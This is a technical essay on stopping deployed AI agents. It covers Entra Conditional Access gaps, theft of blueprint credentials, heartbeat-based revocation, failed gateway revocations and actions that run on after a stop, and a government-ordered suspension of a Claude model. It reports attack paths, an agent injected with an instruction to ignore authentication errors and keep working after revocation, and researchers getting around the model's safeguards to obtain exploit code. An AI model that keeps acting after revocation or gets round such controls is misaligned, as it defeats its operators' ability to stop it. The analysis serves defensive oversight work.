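The broadest way to block agents within a tenant is through Conditional Access, the part of Entra that applies an organisation's rules when a person or program requests a token. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can create a policy that covers all agent identities and all resources, with the result set to "Block". The policy doesn't change any agent or blueprint. People can still create new agents, but those agents can't get tokens either.

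Microsoft recommends running the policy in report-only mode before enforcing it, and its step-by-step instructions leave the policy in that mode. Entra then records what the policy would have blocked but doesn't block it. This is good advice under normal conditions, but an administrator who follows only these steps during an attack will have created a policy that blocks nothing.

The block also does not cover agents without agent identities. Earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry set agents up as generic software accounts, some of which are still in use. Microsoft began moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities in August 2026, and automatic migration began in September.

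A narrower policy can cover only the agents of one blueprint, or only those with a label the organisation has defined. An organisation that labelled its agents by model version could block one version within its own tenant, but this would have the same weaknesses as filtering on APKI's provenance field.

### Agents that act for a signed-in user

Many agents act on behalf of a user. When an employee asks an assistant to find last month's contracts, for example, the assistant should see only the files that the employee may see. Entra handles this with an on-behalf-of exchange. The employee signs in to the chat application, which receives a token addressed to the agent's blueprint. The agent's software exchanges this token, along with one obtained with the blueprint's credential, for a file-store token whose subject is the employee.

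Conditional Access evaluates the subject of a request, which in on-behalf-of traffic is the user. A policy aimed at agent identities therefore does not apply to that traffic, as Microsoft has since clarified in its documentation. The setting's name, "All agent identities", can misleadingly suggest that it covers every agent. An organisation could select it and enforce the block, and every assistant acting on behalf of a user could still work in its files.

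A separate Microsoft policy for these assistants blocks all human users from signing in to any agent. A third policy covers agents that have their own user accounts, because a rule for "all users" does not include those accounts. An organisation needs all three policies to stop all agent activity.

Even then there may be a delay. The policy on human users applies when a user requests a token for an agent. An agent that received one a minute earlier might still be able to exchange it for access to the file store, because that exchange is for a different resource. Microsoft's instructions do not cover this case.

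Disabling the agent identity or the blueprint should avoid the problem, because the on-behalf-of exchange also depends on both. The gap is in the policies, and it matters most when they are used as Microsoft recommends, to put a temporary hold on all agents during an incident before anyone knows which blueprint is at fault.

### Microsoft's warnings about collateral shutdown

Microsoft now warns that disabling a blueprint globally can cause related agents in other tenants to fail or lose functions. The vendor that published the blueprint may have trouble judging how much damage this would do, because Entra doesn't notify it when a customer approves the blueprint. It has to query a tenant to find out, and a vendor with poor records could disable its product without knowing everyone who uses it.

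Within a tenant, the May 2026 version of Microsoft's instructions gave four warnings:

- Agents already at work might begin to fail.
- Microsoft products that expect agent identities to be available might fail or degrade.
- Support and security teams might receive more requests for help as features failed "quietly".
- Teams might build agents on generic application identities instead, which are harder to tell apart from other software.

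Microsoft's examples of affected products include agents in Security Copilot and an agent that helps maintain access policies. A company that blocks all agents during an attack may therefore lose some of the tools it is using to investigate.

The warning about generic identities is more serious for the method as a whole. A block on agent identities works only on accounts that Entra recognises as agents. If a tenant-wide block disables a team's agent and the team rebuilds it on a generic account to meet a deadline, the next block will not reach it, even though nobody meant to evade anything. The first of the two conditions for revocation would then fail. Frequent use of broad blocks could gradually make them less complete.

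By June, Microsoft had shortened the list to the first two warnings. It still acknowledged that its own products might fall back to standard accounts without agent-specific tracking and controls. It has published no figures on how often either kind of fallback happens.

Preventing the creation of agents has wider side effects. An organisation can stop its users from accepting vendors' blueprints only by removing their ability to consent to applications in general, which also blocks ordinary software. To stop Security Copilot from creating agent identities at all, an organisation has to delete the computing capacity that the whole product runs on. Microsoft suggests relying on the Conditional Access block where disabling consent would be too disruptive.

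### Theft of the parent credential

An attacker could use the link between a blueprint and its agents, which lets one administrator stop many agents, to take control of them. Datadog Security Labs, the research group of a monitoring software company, described this risk in June 2026. Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can authenticate as any of its agents, in every tenant that uses it, and use whatever permissions those agents have. Datadog compares this to the Midnight Blizzard attack, in which compromising an application registered in one tenant led to elevated privileges in another. An ordinary application has one identity in each tenant, but a blueprint may have hundreds, each with different permissions.

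Compass Security ran about 460 tests of what insiders with various roles and permissions could do to blueprints, principals and agents, and 60 of the attempts succeeded. The owners of a blueprint and the holders of two administrator roles could carry out every tested action on the blueprint, including adding credentials. Compass says organisations sometimes make junior staff the owners of powerful applications, and expects that the same may happen with blueprints.

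A blueprint principal also always has permission to create new agents, even where the admin centre does not show it. If the blueprint passes permissions on automatically, the new agents receive them too. Disabling the misused agents one at a time therefore does not stop the thief, who can create more. The defender has to act on the parent, as with the stolen signing keys in the Hugging Face case.

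Customers who use a vendor's blueprint can neither see nor manage its credentials, Datadog Security Labs notes in a July 2026 follow-up. They can tell from their sign-in logs when a vendor authenticates with a secret, a password-like string that is easy to leave in code or configuration files, but not when a thief has added a credential and not yet used it.

Recovery is easier than with certificates because the agents have no credentials of their own for the vendor to replace. The vendor can disable the blueprint, remove the stolen credential and any others it doesn't recognise, add a new one for its own service, and re-enable the blueprint. For ordinary applications, Microsoft advises removing other owners before a shutdown, because an owner can reactivate the application. That precaution seems just as necessary for a blueprint if the thief got in through an owner's account.

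If the vendor was sure it had found every credential the thief had added, it could skip the shutdown and just replace the credential. This would lock out the thief and spare the harmless agents. Whichever method it chose, tokens the thief already held would work until they expired.

#### How many agents one blueprint can have

Datadog puts the danger at up to 250 agent identities per blueprint in each tenant. Microsoft says this limit applies only when other companies' platforms create agents with the platforms' own permissions, not when they act with the permissions of a signed-in user. Copilot Studio and Foundry are exempt. Microsoft also says that Agent 365, its product for managing agents, currently has no enforced limit, but that it plans to set one based on tenant size.

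The limit of 250 thus applies only to one way of creating agents, so a thief could control more than 250, and a shutdown could disable more. It is also unclear how the limit applies to a blueprint with several customers. Datadog counts 250 in each tenant, while Microsoft gives the limit as 250 per blueprint and does not mention other tenants. Datadog's reading would allow 10,000 agents for a vendor with 40 customers.

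### One vendor and three customers

Suppose a vendor sells a bookkeeping agent through one blueprint. A law firm has 10 of these agents, a retailer has 60 and a hospital has 130, for a total of 200. The retailer also has 300 agents from other blueprints, 90 of which work only on behalf of signed-in users. At 10:00, one of the retailer's bookkeeping agents pays a false invoice. Assume for now that it is the only harmful agent.

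| Cut | Vendor's agents stopped at the retailer | Other agents stopped at the retailer | Agents stopped at the law firm and hospital | Harmless agents stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the one agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Disable the blueprint principal at the retailer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 59 |
| Disable the blueprint in all tenants | 60 | 0 | 140 | 199 |
| Block all agent identities at the retailer | 60 | 210 | 0 | 269 |
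| The same, and block users from signing in to agents | 60 | 300 | 0 | 359 |

If the agent's sponsor disables it at 10:05, the agent can get no more tokens. A token it obtained at 10:04 would still work until 10:14 if it lasted ten minutes, or until 11:04 if it lasted an hour. Other agents keep running, so this is the best response if somebody at the retailer gave bad instructions to this agent alone.

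If the retailer suspects the product instead, its own administrator can disable the blueprint principal without asking the vendor. This stops 60 agents, and one action restores them all if the suspicion is wrong. If the administrator deleted the principal and the clean-up task ran, someone would have to restore the 60 agents individually.

Now suppose the vendor's latest update has made all 200 agents harmful. The retailer's cuts leave 140 of them running at the law firm and the hospital. Even blocking every agent in the retailer's tenant does not protect the other two customers, and it also stops 300 agents unrelated to the vendor. Unless Microsoft steps in, only the vendor can stop all 200 at once. The retailer can ask the vendor to do so but cannot force it to, and may not know who the other customers are.

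The vendor may hesitate to use the global switch because the hospital's 130 agents may be in the middle of paying suppliers, and some of those payments may be urgent. The switch affects all customers at once, so the vendor can't stop the retailer's agents first and give the hospital an hour's warning. The vendor could instead ask each customer to disable the blueprint principal, which would allow different timing but require three separate decisions.

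If someone steals the vendor's credential and uses it against the retailer, the retailer gains little by disabling the agent it caught, because the thief can switch to another agent or create a new one. Disabling the blueprint principal protects the retailer, except against tokens already issued. The law firm and the hospital remain exposed until the vendor removes the credential or disables the blueprint, and neither can see from its own tenant that the credential has been stolen.

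Datadog advises customers to create a local copy of a vendor's blueprint in their own tenant where they can. With three local blueprints, the class of 200 agents would split into classes of 10, 60 and 130. A thief who stole the retailer's credential would control at most 60 agents, and a mistaken shutdown would affect only one customer. But the vendor could no longer stop a bad update with one command, and if the hospital's administrator was away, its 130 faulty agents would keep paying invoices.

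## How long agents keep working after revocation

An agent that obtained an Entra token a minute before a shutdown can use it until it expires, and an APKI partner can go on accepting a revoked issuer until it refreshes its bundle. Relying parties stop accepting a class at different times. If relying party *i* refuses it *d*ᵢ seconds after the decision to revoke, the revocation delay is

*D* = max(*d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₙ)

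One lost message to a single relying party can therefore lengthen the delay for the whole class. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a way to revoke agents without messaging relying parties.

### Revocation by silence

In Deochake's design, a parent agent signs a short message called a heartbeat at fixed intervals. Its sub-agents must include a recent heartbeat whenever they identify themselves, so the operator can disable all of them by stopping the parent. Suppose the bookkeeping agent signs a heartbeat every ten seconds and has a sub-agent that prepares payments.

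1. The bookkeeping agent creates a key for the sub-agent and a credential that ties the sub-agent to its parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the bookkeeping agent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result to the sub-agent.
3. When the sub-agent contacts the bank, the bank sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with its latest heartbeat.
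4. The bank checks the heartbeat's age, the parent's signature, the tie between parent and sub-agent, and the sub-agent's own signature.

The bank needs only a clock and a copy of the parent's public heartbeat key, so it can do all this without reaching an issuer. Deochake proves the following limit:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε

- W_z is the longest time for which a sub-agent can still identify itself successfully after its parent stops.
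- W_max is the greatest age at which the bank accepts a heartbeat.
- Δ_h is the interval between heartbeats.
- ε is the greatest difference between the parent's clock and the bank's.

Deochake recommends a ten-second interval and uses it with a maximum age of 30 seconds. The limit is then 40 seconds plus any clock error. The interval is added to the maximum age because the bank counts age in whole periods. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 10:00:00 and stops one second later, the bank accepts that heartbeat during the period in which it was signed and the next three, until 10:00:40. The sub-agent keeps its access for 39 seconds after the parent stops. If the parent stops at 10:00:09, the sub-agent keeps its access for 31 seconds.

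The limit is measured from when the parent stops, which may be well after somebody decides to stop it. If the parent stops *s* seconds after that decision, the revocation delay can be as long as *s* + W_max + Δ_h + ε. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to find every running copy of one model family, so *s* can be by far the largest term.

### The 90-fold improvement

Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for access tokens. The figure is the lifetime of a one-hour token (3,600 seconds) divided by 40, so it depends on the token lifetime chosen for comparison.

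| Credential | Lifetime | Lifetime divided by 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, or an APKI certificate by default | 3,600 seconds | 90 |
| The ten-minute Entra token in Compass Security's tests | 600 seconds | 15 |
| Deochake's short-lived certificate, or an Artis token | 300 seconds | 7.5 |

These are all worst cases. If revocation comes at a random point in a credential's life, the average time left is 30 minutes for a one-hour token, two and a half minutes for a five-minute certificate, and about 35 seconds for a heartbeat. On average, the heartbeat therefore shortens the remaining time roughly 51-fold compared with the token and fourfold compared with the certificate.

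The comparison also assumes that the relying party never checks with the issuer whether a credential is still valid. A bank that checks on every request can refuse a revoked agent's next request, sooner than it could with heartbeats. Heartbeats are most useful when relying parties cannot reach the issuer, or when there are too many agents for the issuer to renew every credential every few seconds.

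### Tests with working agents

Deochake ran the tests on a single Apple M2 computer. With the recommended setting, a sub-agent lost access 39.2 seconds after its parent stopped, just inside the 40-second limit. In a three-level hierarchy with an 8-second limit, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds. Deochake lists that test as passed and does not explain the excess, which is small enough to be a timing artefact.

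The largest hierarchy had 49 agents on four levels: one at the top, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. When Deochake stopped the top agent, the other 48 lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. The delay did not grow with depth.

The published checking procedure alone would not give a relying party this result, because it examines only the immediate parent's heartbeat. A coordinator has its own heartbeat key, so it could keep signing for its workers after the top agent stopped. A relying party such as the bank therefore has to check one heartbeat for every level above the agent. Deochake's estimate implies such a check, because the estimated work of checking rises with the number of levels.

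Another test used five workers running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in a sandbox where they could edit files, query a database and run commands. After Deochake stopped their parent, workers with one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in 44.7 seconds. Workers using heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases. A chart in the paper compares 175 calls with zero, omitting those 48. At the recommended setting, the same workers could make about 160 calls in the worst case.

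Heartbeats also worked against an agent that would not stop. Deochake inserted an instruction telling a worker to ignore authentication errors and carry on. With only filters on the model's inputs and outputs, the worker made 20 tool calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it attempted ten calls, and all of them failed.

Heartbeats increased the total time for five tasks by 0.71%, from 19,561 to 19,700 milliseconds. Checking one agent took about 0.2 milliseconds whether the parent had 10 sub-agents or 10,000.

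#### Simulated network failures

Deochake simulated heartbeat loss for 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals instead of measuring it on a real network. Relying parties refused 0.15% of legitimate requests when 10% of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24% when 30% were lost. The rates are low because a sub-agent normally has to miss four heartbeats in a row before it is refused, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, at 10% loss. The rest of the 0.15% probably comes from the start of the run, when a sub-agent that misses its first heartbeat has no earlier one to use.

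This calculation treats losses as independent, but a real fault can cut off many agents at once. Deochake also simulated 100 agents that passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to three others, about 11% of the agents had no route back to the parent and never received a heartbeat, however reliable the links were. Forwarding to five others solved the problem in the simulation. Deochake has not tested heartbeats across several regions of a real network.

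### Stolen keys and silent parents

A stolen sub-agent key is useless without fresh heartbeats from the parent. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real sub-agent both lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. But a thief who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign new heartbeats indefinitely, even after the parent stops. To cut off that thief, every relying party has to remove the parent's public key from its records. This requires sending each of them a message, with the delays that heartbeats were meant to avoid.

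Deochake proposes keeping the heartbeat key in hardware that prevents copying. This is a sensible precaution, because agents in the July attack read a signing key from the server they had broken into. An attacker who controlled the parent's computer might still make the hardware sign heartbeats, but only while the computer was running.

The other weakness is that the bank cannot distinguish a parent that has crashed from one that its operator has stopped. At the recommended setting, harmless sub-agents lose access after at most 40 seconds without a new heartbeat. Deochake calls this unacceptable for mission-critical work and suggests a grace period of *g* extra intervals, which gives

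W_z ≤ W_max + Δ_h + ε + *g*Δ_h

Three extra intervals would raise the limit from 40 to 70 seconds. Handing out heartbeats in advance has much the same effect, since sub-agents can keep using them after the parent stops. Whenever missing heartbeats count as revocation, giving harmless agents more time to survive an outage also lets harmful agents work for longer.

### One heartbeat for a whole class

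Deochake tested heartbeats with parent agents, but an issuer could use them too. In the APKI example, 20,000 agents run one model version. The issuer could sign one heartbeat every ten seconds for all of them, whereas giving each agent a 40-second certificate, renewed halfway through its life, would take 1,000 signatures a second. Sending the 168-byte heartbeat to every agent would use 336 kilobytes a second.

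The root should control the heartbeat service, and the issuer should not have the service's key. Otherwise, somebody who broke into the issuer might steal both keys and keep the class of agents working after revocation. An APKI partner that required these heartbeats could use a day-old bundle and still refuse a revoked issuer about 40 seconds after the heartbeats stopped. The draft's 60-second rule for the root would then have some practical effect on partners.

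Stopping the heartbeats would suspend the class without revoking its issuer. But relying on heartbeats makes an accidental shutdown of the class much more likely.

If the heartbeat service fails for ten minutes, all 20,000 agents lose access within 40 seconds and stay locked out for more than nine minutes. With one such outage a month, the class would lose nearly two hours of access a year even though nobody had decided to revoke it. APKI's one-hour certificates would outlast an issuer outage of the same length.

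#### Expired certificates in Firefox and Chromecast

Ordinary certificates have caused accidental class shutdowns too. In May 2019, the intermediate certificate Mozilla used to sign Firefox add-ons expired. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that almost all add-ons stopped working for millions of users, although Mozilla had already generated a replacement certificate.

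According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), Firefox checked add-ons about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so some people had problems immediately and others much later. Such slow checking would have hindered a deliberate revocation, but here it gave Mozilla some time to respond. With heartbeats, Mozilla would have lost most of that time.

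In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast and Chromecast Audio streaming devices stopped working around the world. CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* (2025) reported that users and independent researchers had traced the failure to an expired intermediate certificate. Google (2025) did not name the cause in its updates. It began distributing a fix on 13 March, about four days after the failure began, and announced on 17 March that the disruption was over. Owners who had reset their devices to try to fix them had to wait up to three days longer. A heartbeat service that recovered would restore its agents much faster, but repair could be similarly slow if the heartbeat key were lost.

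#### Keeping harmless agents running

One remedy is to run two heartbeat servers in different places under the same control. Either server can keep the class of agents working, and the root can revoke the issuer by stopping both.

An agent that can rely on either of two issuers can keep working when one is unavailable. *VERA* (2026), a scheme for withdrawing authority that one agent has delegated to another, requires that an agent stay active if it has a second valid line of authority. If each issuer is unavailable 0.1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are unavailable at the same time only 0.0001% of the time. But revoking a dangerous model version would then require both issuers to act. Requiring a credential from each issuer, as in the two-credential arrangement for APKI, lets either one revoke the class but roughly doubles the downtime of a single issuer, to 0.2%.

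Relying parties could also restrict only the more dangerous actions. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design for agents on supercomputers that always allows reversible actions but allows irreversible ones only while the agent's machine has a current lease, a permission that expires unless renewed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that each delegation record state the longest tolerable revocation delay. It also proposes short-lived permissions and online checks for high-risk powers.

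The bank could apply these ideas by setting its own age limits for heartbeats. It might accept a heartbeat up to an hour old for drafting a payment, but require one less than 30 seconds old for sending the money. A ten-minute outage would then delay payments without stopping the rest of the bookkeeping. But it can be hard to decide which actions are reversible. For example, reading an account doesn't change it, but the bank can't take back the information once the agent has passed it on.

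### Revocations that arrive but have no effect

Heartbeats are one way to handle lost messages, but most current systems send revocation notices instead, and a notice can arrive without stopping the agent. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies agents whose requests pass through tool gateways, servers that check an agent's permission before letting it use a file store or database. Each gateway keeps a local copy of the permissions, so it has to receive notice of a revocation.

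Liu and colleagues tested a system with eight gateways. An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, and each receiver was supposed to pass it on to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored and acknowledged the revocation, so the identity server recorded a successful delivery. The four disconnected gateways then allowed all 112 requests sent to them, and every request changed a file or database. The other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs.

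The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. About half the requests got through because the researchers had cut off half the gateways. The test does not measure how often this fault occurs.

Liu and colleagues then tested the fault on an agent in the middle of its work. The agent, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, attempted ten file and database tasks twice under each condition, and the researchers revoked its permission after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. When it reached only the receivers, the gateways allowed all 344 further calls, which made 145 changes to files and records. The agent made these changes even though it was not very capable, completing only 4 of 60 task attempts across all the conditions.

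The researchers argue that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it is refusing the agent and a separate check finds no further changes during a set period. A "delivered" status on an operator's screen is not evidence of either. If one gateway never gets the notice, the revocation delay *D* is as long as the remaining life of the agent's permission.

If the agents in this experiment used heartbeats, a broken link behind the gateway would not prolong their access, because each agent brings its heartbeat to the gateway itself. But Liu and colleagues rejected heartbeats in a modelled comparison of ten revocation methods, because a missing heartbeat leaves no record that a gateway has enforced a revocation and because the method exceeded their limit on messages. An operator who has to prove that a class of agents has stopped would also need confirmations from the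 gateways.

### Actions already under way

A bank that refuses an agent's new requests may still carry out those it accepted earlier. Suppose that at 10:00 the bookkeeping agent schedules a supplier payment for 17:00, and at 10:05 the root revokes the agent's issuer. The bank starts refusing the agent's requests within a minute, but it still sends the payment at 17:00 unless it checks the agent's authority again.

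In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) tried to stop tasks that had already started, using a local system with a stand-in for the outside service. Cancelling the task did not prevent its final action in either attempt. Withdrawing the authority behind the task prevented new permissions, but the service still accepted the action. When the service itself also checked for withdrawn authority, it refused the action in both attempts. These few tests show how the failure works but don't measure how common it is. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, found related failures in widely used agent frameworks, where an action could take effect after the framework had reported a cancellation or timeout.

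The remedy is to check authority when an action takes effect. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave coding agents permission to publish software, then withdrew that permission before they published. All twelve unauthorised changes went through when the publishing service checked only the state of the software, but none did when it also checked the permission as it made each change. In separate timing tests, the extra check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

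The total time during which harm can continue is at most

*E* = *t* + *D* + *q*

where *t* is the time taken to notice the problem and decide to revoke, *D* is the revocation delay, and *q* is the longest time that an accepted action can wait before it takes effect without another check. If the company takes 20 minutes to notice a problem and the bank holds payments for up to seven hours, the total with one-hour tokens is 8 hours and 20 minutes. Heartbeats reduce it to about 7 hours and 21 minutes. Checking each payment again before it leaves makes *q* zero, which brings the total with heartbeats down to about 21 minutes.

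In a class revocation, this second check would make the bank block every payment the class had scheduled, including wages and rent arranged by harmless agents. Zhu and Wang's method lets waiting work continue if another valid authority independently supports it, so a company's accountant could approve the payroll herself. Someone at each affected company would have to do this before the payments fell due. Payments that left before the bank applied the revocation would stay paid, because the method accounts for completed actions but does not reverse them.

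## Cutting off one model version

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched off Claude Fable 5 for every customer, three days after releasing it. The suspension lasted about 18 days. Anthropic stopped running the model and did not use agent credentials. The case shows that a provider (the company that runs a model on its servers for customers) can cut off a model version for all its customers without them.

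### How the Fable 5 suspension happened

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content and block the model from responding when they find it.

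Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

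Officials first made informal requests, speaking with Anthropic for hours early on Friday 12 June, but could not get it to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called again at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

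Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. It required Anthropic to suspend exports of both models to all destinations and to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Export control experts questioned his authority, because customers use such models remotely and the export rules do not cover remote access. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also described this use of export laws as unprecedented.

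Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off US citizens. But giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export, as the law firm Steptoe explains, so Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality. It had no reliable way to verify this in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. American customers therefore lost access for lack of a credential identifying the user's nationality, rather than the agent's model.

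#### Four and a half hours from order to shutdown

In *13th June 2026*, Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5. His script sent the model a short message about once a minute through Anthropic's programming interface (API). The last reply arrived just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern time, and the next request failed at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the order. Axios reports that users generally lost access at about 10 p.m.

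Anthropic also had to act through other companies. In a status notice dated 9:26 p.m., Amazon Web Services (AWS) told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Anthropic does not explain in its statements why time passed between the order and the shutdown, so the delay is poor evidence of how fast a provider could act in an emergency.

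The models returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS's model-hosting service the same day.

### Who lost service and what they used instead

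The known losses extend well beyond Anthropic's own website. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry lost access to the model, and GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its coding assistant. Partners who used Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities lost it too. The order also covered Anthropic's own staff, which includes many foreign nationals.

There is little evidence of how much disruption or loss this caused. The company statements and news reports give no count of customers affected, agents stopped or money lost. Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that many people may not have been using it. On Copilot's business plans, for example, Fable 5 was off until an administrator enabled it.

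Substitutes were available immediately. Willison's error message told him to use Opus 4.8, an older Claude model, and GitHub kept that model and two smaller ones running. The Next Web reported that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 went back to earlier Opus models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and called this a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. The research firm Gartner advised companies to choose a replacement for each kind of work rather than rely on Anthropic's automatic substitution, and to pause work that could not tolerate lower quality.

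Other warnings were about future shutdowns. In CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, Nadia Kadhim of the research non-profit Aithos said that European hospitals, energy providers and banks could lose necessary services without proper notice, but she did not name any that had. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too little time for most companies to build important work around it. Withdrawing a version that companies had relied on for a year would probably do more damage, but we can't estimate how much from this case.

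The shutdown may also have removed little risk. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and says that all of them, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government's response was out of proportion. If they are right, anyone who wanted this help could still get it from another model that evening.

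### Shutdown by the provider compared with revocation

Suppose the bookkeeping agent runs on Fable 5. At 9:59 p.m. its next request to the model fails. The agent's software, credential and bank access are unaffected, and if the company has set up Opus 4.8 as a substitute, the agent can resume within seconds. If a root had instead revoked an issuer for Fable 5, the model would have kept working, but the bank would have refused the agent until it got a credential for another model.

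| | The provider stops running the model | Relying parties refuse its credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | The provider and any cloud companies that host the model | The issuer one level up, or each relying party |
| Proof of which model an agent runs | Not needed | Needed |
| Copies on other people's machines | Keep running, with full access | Keep running, but lose access where the credential is required |
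| Work that involves no relying party | Stops | Continues |
| What a harmless agent needs to resume | Another model | Another model and a credential for it |

If a model runs only on the servers of its provider and the provider's partners, a shutdown by the provider is simpler and more complete than revoking credentials. The provider already knows which model it is running, so it doesn't need labels. The shutdown also works whether or not banks and websites ask for agent credentials, so neither of the two conditions for revocation applies.

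Revocation would also not have prevented the harm that officials feared in June. A user who asks Fable 5 to find flaws in code gets the answer directly from Anthropic, so no bank or website checks a credential. An attacker might use the answer weeks later, without an agent or with one that presents no credential.

#### A provider that will not act

Credentials are more useful when a provider refuses to withdraw a model or takes a long time to decide. On 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to act hours before they had an order compelling it to. If the model had had its own credential issuer, a bank that shared the officials' concern could have stopped trusting that issuer during those hours, without waiting for them or Anthropic. The bank could also have been more selective, for example by letting Fable 5 agents read account balances but refusing their payments.

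The bank might have been wrong. Anthropic disputed the finding from the start, and two days later more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. But a mistake by the bank would have affected only its own customers, and it could have accepted the issuer again the next morning.

#### Models that anyone can host

A provider cannot withdraw a model from machines it does not control. The main case is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) for others to download. The developer can stop offering the file and ask hosting companies to remove the model, but people who already have the file can keep running it. Anyone who stole the weights of a closed model could do the same.

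Otsuka and colleagues note that copies of the same weights can run in many places at once, and that only a link to specific hardware can keep each copy unique. So nobody has a complete list of the agents to stop. Relying parties don't need one if they require a model credential from every agent, but then they must decide who can issue it. The developer may not know the people running its model. Hosting companies can vouch only for models on their own servers, which leaves out people who already have no issuer because they run agents on their own machines.

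### How a relying party learns which model an agent runs

The simplest method is a label that the agent or its operator supplies. It takes almost no effort and helps with honest operators, who may not know that a version has become dangerous, but a dishonest operator can supply a false label. Developer documentation does not solve this. A model card, for example, describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it gives no cryptographic guarantee that a running model is the one described.

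An issuer's signed statement is more reliable if the issuer has its own evidence. The APKI draft's provenance field is weak here because the issuer belongs to the operator. A developer that hosts its own model has better evidence because it can see which version each customer's account uses. But an operator could still make a few calls to an approved model to qualify for the credential, then use a different model for the real work.

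Attestation aims to show what is running at the moment of the request. For a model on the operator's own machine, it could work like this:

1. A security chip or protected part of the processor computes a hash of the software and weights as they load.
2. The bank sends a random number.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the random number with a key that the operator cannot extract.
4. The bank verifies the signature and compares the hash with those of the versions it accepts.

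The key that signs the agent's requests has to stay inside the same protected environment. Otherwise the operator could attest an approved model on one machine and send requests from another. The hash also has to cover the software that runs the model, because an altered program could load the approved weights and ignore their output. Even an unaltered agent might repeat instructions that another model wrote.

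The operator's hardware can't attest the weights of a hosted model such as Fable 5, because they are on the provider's servers. Only the provider can vouch for them. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) reports that Anthropic's API already names the model that answered. But the operator receives the API's response first and could change the name before showing it to the bank, so the bank would need a response signed by the provider.

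#### The cost of demanding better proof

Suppose 10,000 agents deal with the bank and 1,000 of them run a version the bank wants to refuse. Of those 1,000 agents, 600 have a correct label, 300 have none and 100 have a false one. Of the 9,000 agents on other models, 2,700 have no label.

| The bank's rule | Agents on the withdrawn version that it stops | Agents on other models that it stops |
|---|---|---|
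| Refuse agents whose label names the version | 600 | 0 |
| Refuse those and all unlabelled agents | 900 | 2,700 |
| Accept only agents with reliable attestation of another version | 1,000 | All that cannot provide attestation |

Under the second rule, the bank blocks nine agents on other models for each additional dangerous agent it stops. The 100 agents with false labels still get through. The third rule stops them, but at present it would also block most honest operators, because few could supply the evidence. The bank could reduce the damage by applying the strictest rule only to large payments.

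### One agent, several models

All these methods assume that an agent runs one identifiable model. In practice, several things make that hard to establish.

#### Routing

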